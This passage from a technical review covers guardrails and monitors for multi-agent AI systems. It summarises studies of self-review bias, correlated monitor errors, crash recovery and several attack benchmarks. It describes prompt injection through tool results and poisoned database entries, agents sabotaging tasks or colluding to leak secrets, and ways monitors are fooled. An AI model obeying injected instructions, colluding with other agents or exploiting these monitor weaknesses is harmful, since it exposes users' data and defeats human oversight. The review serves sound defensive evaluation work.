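A developer can run one central guardrail for the whole group, give each agent its own, or combine the two. No study described here directly compares how all three designs perform when a guardrail fails, so the following table is based on how each one works.

| Arrangement | If one guardrail crashes | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Every agent stops or runs unchecked | One service to maintain, but a slow check holds up everyone | It can compare agents, but its mistakes affect the whole group |
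| One per agent | Only that agent stops or runs unchecked | Each new agent needs its own guardrail | No guardrail covers the whole group, and copies of one model share errors |
| Layers of both | The other layer can still catch some violations | Most checks and most delay | Smallest if the layers use different evidence and methods |

Layers help less if the designers of each layer assume that another will catch the problem, much as agents in the sepsis teams left problems to one another. The rule for combining the layers' answers also matters, because if every layer must approve an action, one layer that crashes and fails closed can stop the whole system.

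### When the guardrail shares the agent's mistakes

Often the cheapest guardrail is to have the agent's own model review what it has just done. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as reviewers of their own code and other actions. Models rated an action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier output in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation.

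In one experiment, a model wrote code patches and rated how likely they were to be correct. When it rated them in a new conversation, it rated a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated them in the turn after writing them, and to 89% when it rated them in the same response. In another setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed an injected instruction.

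Simply telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, and more reasoning did not reliably help. The remedy was to present the action in a new conversation. Standard tests can miss the problem because they usually have the reviewer rate another model's work, and the rating for such work stayed at 99% in all three formats. Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts, so the size of the effect in long tasks is uncertain.

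Using a different model for the guardrail does not make its errors independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) detects shared errors by giving two models a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, whichever statement is true. The correlation between the models' errors was about 0.25. By the formula for effective votes in the previous section, two such guardrails would count as 1.6 independent ones. Mixing model families lowered the correlation but did not eliminate the shared errors.

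Having a different model audit a plan can even work worse than having the model audit its own. In an experiment in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), 4.5% of attacks succeeded when a model audited its own plans, compared with 10.3% when another company's model audited them. The paper attributes this to similar safety training at different companies. Similar training could explain why the second model was no better, but not why it let through more than twice as many attacks. The second model may have been a weaker auditor for this task.

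Checking a guardrail with a second model also has limits. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a separate model to predict when a guardrail's verdict is wrong. On unfamiliar data, one version improved one guardrail's accuracy by 14.4 percentage points but another's by only 1.2. The benefit was generally smaller for guardrails that were already more accurate.

### Counting sources instead of votes

Guardrails that vote need independent sources of evidence as much as agents do. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested 12 monitors that decided whether an agent should pay an invoice. The monitors ran on four families of small models, and each checked the payment against one of three sources of evidence.

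Under Zanolini's rule, a payment goes through only if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources between them. One forged source is therefore not enough to get a fraudulent payment approved, and a correct payment can go through even if most monitors wrongly reject it. On new data, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule, which was equally safe, blocked 7.4%.

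The rule has a precise limit. Let M be the set of all monitors, A any set that an attack can fool into approving a bad payment, and R any set that an attack can fool into rejecting a good one. A rule that always makes the right decision exists only if

A ∪ R ≠ M

for every possible A and R. If A and R together include every monitor, the approvals for a good payment could come from exactly the monitors that would approve a bad one, so no rule can tell the two cases apart.

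The 12 language-model monitors failed this test because, under one attack, only monitors of a single source still approved a correct payment. Adding a monitor that used ordinary code to compare fields allowed the group to pass for all the attacks Zanolini had measured. In a less formal test, three leading models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) in all but one case ignored planted instructions to reject correct payments.

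Zanolini's method requires facts that independent records can confirm. In the email system, one monitor could check the figures against the database and another could check the address against the user's request. Neither record would show whether a translation has the right tone.

### Delay from models and from code

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed several guardrails on the same safe tasks for simulated robots, excluding the time taken by the robots' own planning:

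| How the guardrail decides | Average delay per task |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules in code (AgentSpec) | About 0 seconds |
| One call to a specially trained model per check | 0.12 to 0.60 seconds |
| A general model adapts the rules to each scene | 7.59 seconds |
| Several model calls debate each instruction | 9.72 seconds |
| A general model reasons about every action | 22.81 seconds |

Other measurements follow the same pattern. The code-based checks that Sidik and colleagues built for their self-reorganising system took less than half a millisecond per call. The classifier in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which returns only "allow" or "block", had a median delay of 19 to 25 milliseconds, excluding network time. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), a model that checked whether a tool call matched the user's intent took 200 to 2,200 milliseconds.

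Some guardrails slow the whole task more than others. Checks in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds each and made up only 7.24% of total task time. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which uses a model to judge a coding agent's critical operations, lengthened the average task from 60 to 108 seconds and raised its cost by 38%.

Running faster checks first can avoid most of the delay of checking actions with a model. Agent-Sentry sends a tool call to a model only if its faster checks cannot decide. With a trained classifier as the first layer, only 3.1% of actions reached the model, and the average delay fell from 2.4 to 0.073 seconds per run. With hand-designed rules as the first layer, 31% of actions did. A changing group of agents might need the model more often because more of its behaviour would be unfamiliar.

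### Recovering after a block or a crash

In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), explaining blocks to the agent so that it could revise its plan increased the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds. Most agents did not get stuck in repeated revisions.

Retries need a limit for safety as well as speed. If a guardrail had an independent 5% chance of missing the same violation on each attempt, the violation would have a 14% chance of getting through within three attempts and a 40% chance within ten.

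A crash raises a different problem, because the system may not know whether the action took place. There are several common ways to recover, each with its own risk:

| Response | How it works | Risk in the email system |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Repeat the failed step | The recipient gets the email twice |
| Checkpoint | Save the agent's state so that work can resume from there | A checkpoint saved before the email went out has no record of it |
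| Rollback | Return the agent or the whole group to a checkpoint | The email remains in the recipient's inbox |
| Replacement | Start a new agent in place of the failed one | The new agent may lack the old one's guardrails or repeat its work |

After an irreversible action, the most the system can do is reduce the damage, for example by sending a correction.

### Preventing duplicates is not recovery

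In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) studied what happens when a tool call changes an outside system but the agent never receives confirmation. An operation is idempotent if repeating the same request has no further effect. For example, an email service could give each request a unique key and ignore a second request with the same key.

Xu's full system combined this with a ledger and reconciliation. The ledger records an action before it starts and again when it finishes. After a crash, reconciliation queries the outside service to check whether the action took place. If the query cannot determine this, the action remains unresolved.

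Xu recorded 96 model responses from 24 constructed cases and replayed them while injecting ten kinds of fault. The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and changing the status of a case. There were 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, with the following results on each:

| Version | Action happened more than once | Outcome left unclear | Action missing from the ledger's completed entries |
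|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 170 |
| Without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Without the ledger | 0 of 300 | 0 of 100 | 170 of 170 |
| Each of three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The study takes its title from the version without reconciliation. That version never repeated an action, but after every crash that followed an action, it could not tell whether the action had happened. The results in the last column partly follow from the design, since a system without a ledger cannot have a completed ledger entry. The recovery rates are more informative. The full system recovered in all 300 applicable trials, and the version without the ledger recovered in 200.

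Xu also compared failing open with failing closed when an agent's authorisation was invalid or outdated. The fail-open version carried out all 100 unauthorised actions, and the fail-closed versions carried out none. The simplest fail-closed version was as fast as the fail-open one. The experiment did not test what happens when the program that checks authorisation crashes.

The full system completed about one seventh as many actions per second as the version that failed open. When Xu caused failures in saving evidence of actions, the full system left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it does not mark an action complete without that evidence. The trials reused a small set of cases on one computer at a time, with a target system that Xu controlled, so they cannot show how often these failures occur in real services or in groups of agents.

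### Matching the recovery to the fault

Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested whether an orchestrator recovers better if it first identifies the type of fault. Their orchestrator repairs badly formed requests, refetches outdated information and checks contradictory evidence against another source. If a tool times out, the orchestrator waits and retries, or switches to an equivalent tool. A fixed budget limits the number of attempts, and a verifier checks the result.

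The main experiment used 100 synthetic tasks, five recovery strategies, six fault levels and three repetitions, for 9,000 runs. The self-healing orchestrator completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for retrying alone, 93.8% for making a new plan after each failure, and 70.1% for a fixed workflow without recovery.

Diagnosis helped most when few recovery attempts were allowed. In a separate test at two fault levels, the self-healing orchestrator succeeded in 94.0% of runs with a single recovery attempt, compared with 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for replanning. With five attempts, all three succeeded in more than 99% of runs. If extra attempts use few resources and do no harm, simple retries may be enough.

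When tools returned wrong but plausible results with no error message, the orchestrator returned an undetected wrong answer in 17.6% of runs without its verifier and in none with it. The verifier used each task's own success criteria, which a real system would rarely have, so the zero rate is closer to a best case than to an expected result.

The main experiments simulated the agents' behaviour instead of running a language model. In a smaller test with a live model, all three recovery strategies completed all 30 of their runs, so the test could not show which was best. In another live test, turning the verifier off lowered success from 100% to 96.7%, a difference of one run in 30.

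The tools in the main experiment mostly looked up information or did calculations, so repeating a call was harmless. But if the notification agent's email tool sent a message and the confirmation was lost, the orchestrator's usual response to a timeout would send the message again. Suresh Babu and Agrawal recommend stricter recovery rules for irreversible actions. For the email tool, the system should check whether the mail service accepted the message, retry only if it did not, and ask a person if the check is inconclusive.

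Replacing an agent makes it harder to prevent a second email. Xu's system calculates each request's key partly from the request's content, so a replacement notification agent that worded the same summary differently might produce a new key. The trials replayed fixed responses, so they did not test this case. To prevent the duplicate, the program around the agents would have to give the task's email one permanent identifier and pass that identifier to whichever agent takes over.

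## How far do attack benchmarks test changing systems?

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks and scoring rules for testing different systems in the same way. The MAS-Guard experiments drew on four multi-agent benchmarks. TAMAS (Kavathekar and colleagues) is designed to cover many kinds of attack, and ACIArena (An and colleagues) to study how an attack on one agent spreads to the rest. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) checks for private data in messages and memory that users never see. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the OmniLeak workflow, in which one poisoned database entry may lead a group of agents to email secrets to an outsider.

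| | TAMAS | ACIArena | AgentLeak | OMNI-LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Jobs in news, education, finance, healthcare and law | Problems in mathematics, coding, science and medicine | Office work in healthcare, finance, law and business | Questions about an employee database |
| Size | 300 attacked cases, 100 harmless tasks | 1,356 attacked cases | 1,000 scenarios, half of them attacked | 3,000 attacked runs per model |
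| Software | AutoGen, CrewAI | Six systems, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and CAMEL | LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGPT, MetaGPT | A purpose-built system |
| Structure | Four agents, with an orchestrator, fixed turns or free handoffs | Each system's preset structure | A coordinator and a worker | An orchestrator and, in the basic version, two specialists |
| Attacks | Six types | 28, through inputs, agents' instructions or messages | 32 classes in six families | Ten, each in two versions |
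| Main score | Safety combined with use of the right tools | Attack success, and task success with and without an attack | Share of runs that leak, for each channel | Average number of queries per successful theft |

### What the benchmarks found

Half of the attack types in TAMAS work through text: a malicious addition to the user's request, a false claim of authority, or an instruction hidden in a tool's result. In the other half, one agent sabotages the task, two agents collude, or two agents contradict each other. Across ten models, instructions hidden in tool results succeeded in an average of 27.4% of cases when AutoGen's orchestrator planned the work, and 56.4% when the agents took turns in a fixed order.

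Topology explains only part of the differences in how often attacks succeed. An and colleagues tried one attack on several combinations of topology and roles. With the same topology, the attack nearly always succeeded under one set of roles and largely failed under another. A test result may therefore stop applying when an orchestrator rewrites a role, even if the links between agents stay the same.

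Changing an agent's model can have a similar effect. When every agent in the basic OMNI-LEAK system ran on Claude Sonnet 4, none of the 3,000 attacked runs leaked data. When only the orchestrator ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and the specialists ran on GPT-4.1 mini, the system leaked data about once in every 6 to 16 queries. According to Naik and colleagues, the weaker agent's rewording hid the malicious intent from the orchestrator. If an adaptive system adds even one agent on a cheaper model, an earlier good test result could stop being valid.

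AgentLeak shows that a test that checks only final answers can miss many leaks. A typical scenario contains 29 private fields, of which the task requires three. The benchmark applies a strict standard, counting the exposure of any field the task did not require as a leak, even if no outsider received it. The two-agent system leaked a field into its final answer in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for a single agent, but the two-agent system also leaked a field into its internal messages in 68.8% of runs. In 41.7% of runs, the final answer was clean although the internal messages or shared memory were not.

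In a set of harmless scenarios, a filter on the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 48% to 1%, but internal leaks stayed at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter for messages and memory, which reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% but also lowered task success from 78.6% to 73.9%. It masked any field outside the scenario's list of allowed fields. A real system would need an equally accurate list and would have to update it whenever an agent's role changed.

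### What can change during a run

The next table shows how much of an adaptive system's behaviour each benchmark covers.

| | TAMAS | ACIArena | AgentLeak | OMNI-LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does membership change? | No | No | No | No |
| Do roles change? | No | No | No | No |
| Does the topology change? | Partly: in one set-up, each agent chooses who acts next | No | No | No |
| Do permissions change? | No | No | No | No, they depend on the user |
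| Are there ordinary faults? | No | No | No | No |
| Does it score harmless tasks? | Yes, without an attack | Yes, with and without an attack | Leaks throughout, task success in small subsets | Yes, with and without an attack |
| Can the attacker adjust to the defence? | No, it tests no defences | Not in the 1,356 cases, but in a separate test | No | No, it tests no defences |

Some attacks rewrite an agent's instructions or add a malicious tool, but these changes are part of the set-up. None of the benchmarks tests whether a guardrail can tell a legitimate change from a malicious one while the system is working.

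OMNI-LEAK compares groups of different sizes. On its smallest database, a lone database agent running GPT-4.1 fell for an attack about once in 167 queries, while the basic three-agent system did so about once in 42. The attacker's goal also differed, because the lone agent could not send email and had to copy the data to a public table instead. The comparison suggests that single-agent results are a poor guide to groups, but it does not cover groups that grow mid-task.

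Ordinary faults are absent from these benchmarks because they make attack results harder to interpret. El Yagoubi and colleagues discarded 21 runs that timed out or left incomplete records. Excluding them makes sense when measuring leaks, but a study of faults would need those runs.

Some changes also last beyond a single run. For example, MetaGen stores a new role for later tasks. Chu found that none of the benchmarks in a survey covering work up to April 2026 tested attacks that build up across sessions. *Loose Lips* (2026) addresses part of this gap with a benchmark for privacy in conversations with lasting memory. TAMAS and AgentLeak do not test this separately.

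### A common test bed for graph-based detectors

Detectors that use the communication graph also need a shared test, since different teams' results for G-Safeguard varied widely. Mateo-Torrejón and Sánchez-Macián presented one, GAMMAF, in 2026. According to Zhao and colleagues, GAMMAF simulates a debate and plants malicious agents among the debaters, so testers know which agents the detector should flag. Its measures include attack success and AUROC.

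One of GAMMAF's measures also counts wrong answers that no attacker caused. But the benchmark does not label ordinary faults, such as an agent working from outdated data, so it cannot show whether a detector would find them.

Results from debates may not carry over to teams with specialised roles. An and colleagues point out that G-Safeguard was designed for agents with identical profiles that settle questions by majority vote. They tested it on an AutoGen coding team against hijacking attacks, which try to make the team follow the attacker's instructions. G-Safeguard lowered the attacks' success rate from 92.8% to 67.2%, but the team's success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 57.8% to 40.0%.

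### What the scores leave out

ACIArena's main scores count finished tasks, so a wrongly blocked message affects them only if the task then fails. A text classifier lowered MetaGPT's success on harmless coding tasks from 57.8% to 25.6%, but the drop does not show how many harmless messages the classifier flagged. *LumiMAS* (2025), a study of monitoring, reports false alarms directly. Its use of a second agent to review each alarm cut the false-alarm rate by about 60% but also slightly reduced detection.

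**Severity.** OMNI-LEAK counts an attack as a failure if the secrets go to the wrong outside address, even though the data has still escaped. In TAMAS, a collusion attack succeeds only if both agents carry out their part. When GPT-4o agents took fixed turns, the attack succeeded in 6% of cases, but at least one of the two agents used its malicious tool in 48%. AgentLeak defines a weighted score in which a social security number counts twice as much as an email address, but El Yagoubi and colleagues could not report it because they had recorded only whether each channel leaked, not which fields.

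AgentLeak reports an attack success rate of 79.9%, counting an attack as successful if any protected field leaked through any channel. But internal messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, compared with 70.6% of runs with weak attacks and 66.3% with strong ones. Many of the leaks counted as successful attacks may therefore have happened anyway. A fairer measure would subtract the leak rate for the same scenarios without an attack.

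**Credit for refusing.** TAMAS sorts attacked runs into immediate refusals (R), refusals after the agents have started (D), attempts that fail (F) and successful attacks (A). From the percentage in each group, it calculates

safety = R + 0.5D − 0.5F − A

before rescaling the result. Suppose a permission check blocked every malicious tool call, but the agents never refused. All the runs would fall into F, for a score of −50 on a scale from −100 to 100, even though no attack had succeeded. The formula measures the agents' caution as well as the system's safety, so it is unsuitable for ranking guardrails that work outside the model.

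A system that completes few tasks can appear to resist attacks. CAMEL had the lowest attack success in much of ACIArena, and no hijacking attack succeeded on its medical tasks with GPT-4o mini, but it solved only 7.3% of those tasks even without an attack. An and colleagues conclude that it often failed to carry out the injected instructions rather than resisting them. A defence can also make a system look safer by making it less able to do its tasks. On MetaGPT, a guardrail called AGrail cut the success rate of hijacking attacks from 79.4% to 11.7%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 57.8% to 6.7%.

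### Judges that are language models

TAMAS uses GPT-4o to judge outcomes that a simple check on tool calls cannot settle. Kavathekar and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels on 140 runs, using the F1 score, which falls when a judge misses cases or raises false alarms. GPT-4o was least reliable on attacks that depend on how agents interact, scoring 80% on sabotage by one agent and 75% on contradicting agents. It scored 100% on both kinds of prompt injection.

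In AgentLeak, a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, found 82% of the detected leaks, mostly paraphrases that pattern matching had missed. The full detection process wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean text segments. If a run contained ten clean segments and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false detection would be about 39%. False detections are probably much less of a problem in AgentLeak itself, since an expert confirmed 94 of 100 sampled leaks. But a growing group of agents sends more messages, so the same detection process could make the group appear to leak more even if the agents' behaviour stayed the same.

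OMNI-LEAK searches the outgoing email for the exact secrets instead of using a model judge. This search is more predictable, but it would miss data that an agent had reworded or reformatted.

### Utility while an attack is under way

TAMAS measures utility only on harmless runs, as the share of required tools that the agents call, so it can miss damage from attacks that fail. On the largest OMNI-LEAK database, for example, GPT-4.1 answered 92.0% of ordinary questions correctly without an attack, but only 61.6% with an injected instruction present. The attempted data theft succeeded only about once in 18 queries.

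A defence can also look free on harmless tasks and still be costly under attack. These are the results for ACI-Sentinel, An and colleagues' own defence, on a team of coding agents built with AgentVerse:

| | Unprotected | With ACI-Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks solved | 60.0% | 62.2% |
| Hijacking attacks that succeed | 50.3% | 11.7% |
| Tasks solved during hijacking attacks | 52.8% | 36.7% |
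| Disruption attacks that succeed | 60.4% | 73.8% |

ACI-Sentinel stopped most of the hijacking, but the team then finished fewer of the users' tasks. It also did worse against attacks meant to make the task fail. A benchmark that covered only hijacking and harmless tasks would have missed both problems.

### Fixed attacks and resistant models

An and colleagues generated ACIArena's attacks with a program that repeatedly altered them and kept the versions that worked best against a range of systems. Every defence faces the same resulting attacks, whereas a real attacker can learn from failures. ACI-Sentinel did much worse in the test described earlier, where the researchers tuned attacks to it.

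Fixed attacks also become outdated as models improve. The OMNI-LEAK attacks worked about once in every four to nine queries against GPT-4.1 mini, but caused almost no leaks in the MAS-Guard experiments, which used newer models. Claude Sonnet 4's perfect result comes from ten attacks repeated many times, so it is weak evidence about attacks outside that set.

How much a defence lowers attack success depends partly on how well the model already resists the attacks, so that score alone is not enough to judge the defence. Multi-CaMeL, for example, cut attack success from 36.1% to zero with GPT-4.1, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without the defence.

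A full evaluation needs tests on at least one vulnerable model as well as scripted harmful actions, like those in the DelegateGuard tests. Scripting ensures that every attack reaches the guardrail, but it cannot show how often attacks would succeed in practice.

### A proposed test with three changes in one run

The test below is a proposal and has no results behind it. It uses the email system with an added reviewer, which compares the summary with the department figures before the email goes out. The reviewer normally receives the figures twice, once directly from the database agent and once through the orchestrator. Three events then occur:

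1. **An agent joins.** The staff directory shows that the recipient reads only Portuguese, so the orchestrator adds a translation agent.
2. **A channel disappears.** The orchestrator removes the direct link from the database agent to the reviewer to save on messages.
3. **A message is lost.** The test program drops the message in which the orchestrator forwards the figures to the reviewer.

Neither of the last two events should do much harm alone, because the reviewer would still get one copy of the figures. If both happen, the reviewer gets no copy and should request the figures again or hold the email. The danger is that it instead approves a fluent Portuguese summary without checking it.

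To separate the effects, a researcher would run all eight combinations of the three events, each with and without an attack and with and without the guardrail. That makes 32 conditions. With 100 runs in each, success rates would have a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, at a cost of 3,200 runs per model. If S is the success rate, the extra effect of combining the last two events is

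S(both) − S(link removed) − S(message lost) + S(neither)

With invented rates of 40%, 94%, 93% and 95%, this comes to −52 points. Based on separate tests of the two events, the expected success rate would have been about 92%.

In the attacked runs, a database record would contain an instruction to add an agent that the task does not need. The guardrail would have to accept the translator and reject this agent, so a guardrail that blocked or allowed every change would not score well. After each failure, the attacker could revise the instruction, up to a limit that is the same for every defence. The program should force the three events at fixed points so that conditions match, and a separate set of runs could leave the changes to the orchestrator.

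| What to record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Members, roles, links and permissions after every change | Whether the guardrail was applying an outdated policy |
| Every guardrail decision, including approvals | False alarms per harmless check |
| Every message sent, received, blocked or lost | Whether the reviewer approved a summary without the figures |
| Each private field and everyone who received it | How serious a leak was, even if the attack only partly succeeded |
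| Whether one correct email reached the right person | Utility with and without an attack |
| Time from each event to its detection and repair | How long the system ran in a weakened state |
| Links and permissions that remain afterwards | Whether the translator kept access it no longer needed |

Ordinary code could score most of these, including the figures, the recipient and the number of emails. A model judge would be needed only for questions of meaning, such as whether the translation hints at a department head's sick leave. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts from every condition, because a judge that is accurate for the original group may be less accurate when the messages are in Portuguese.
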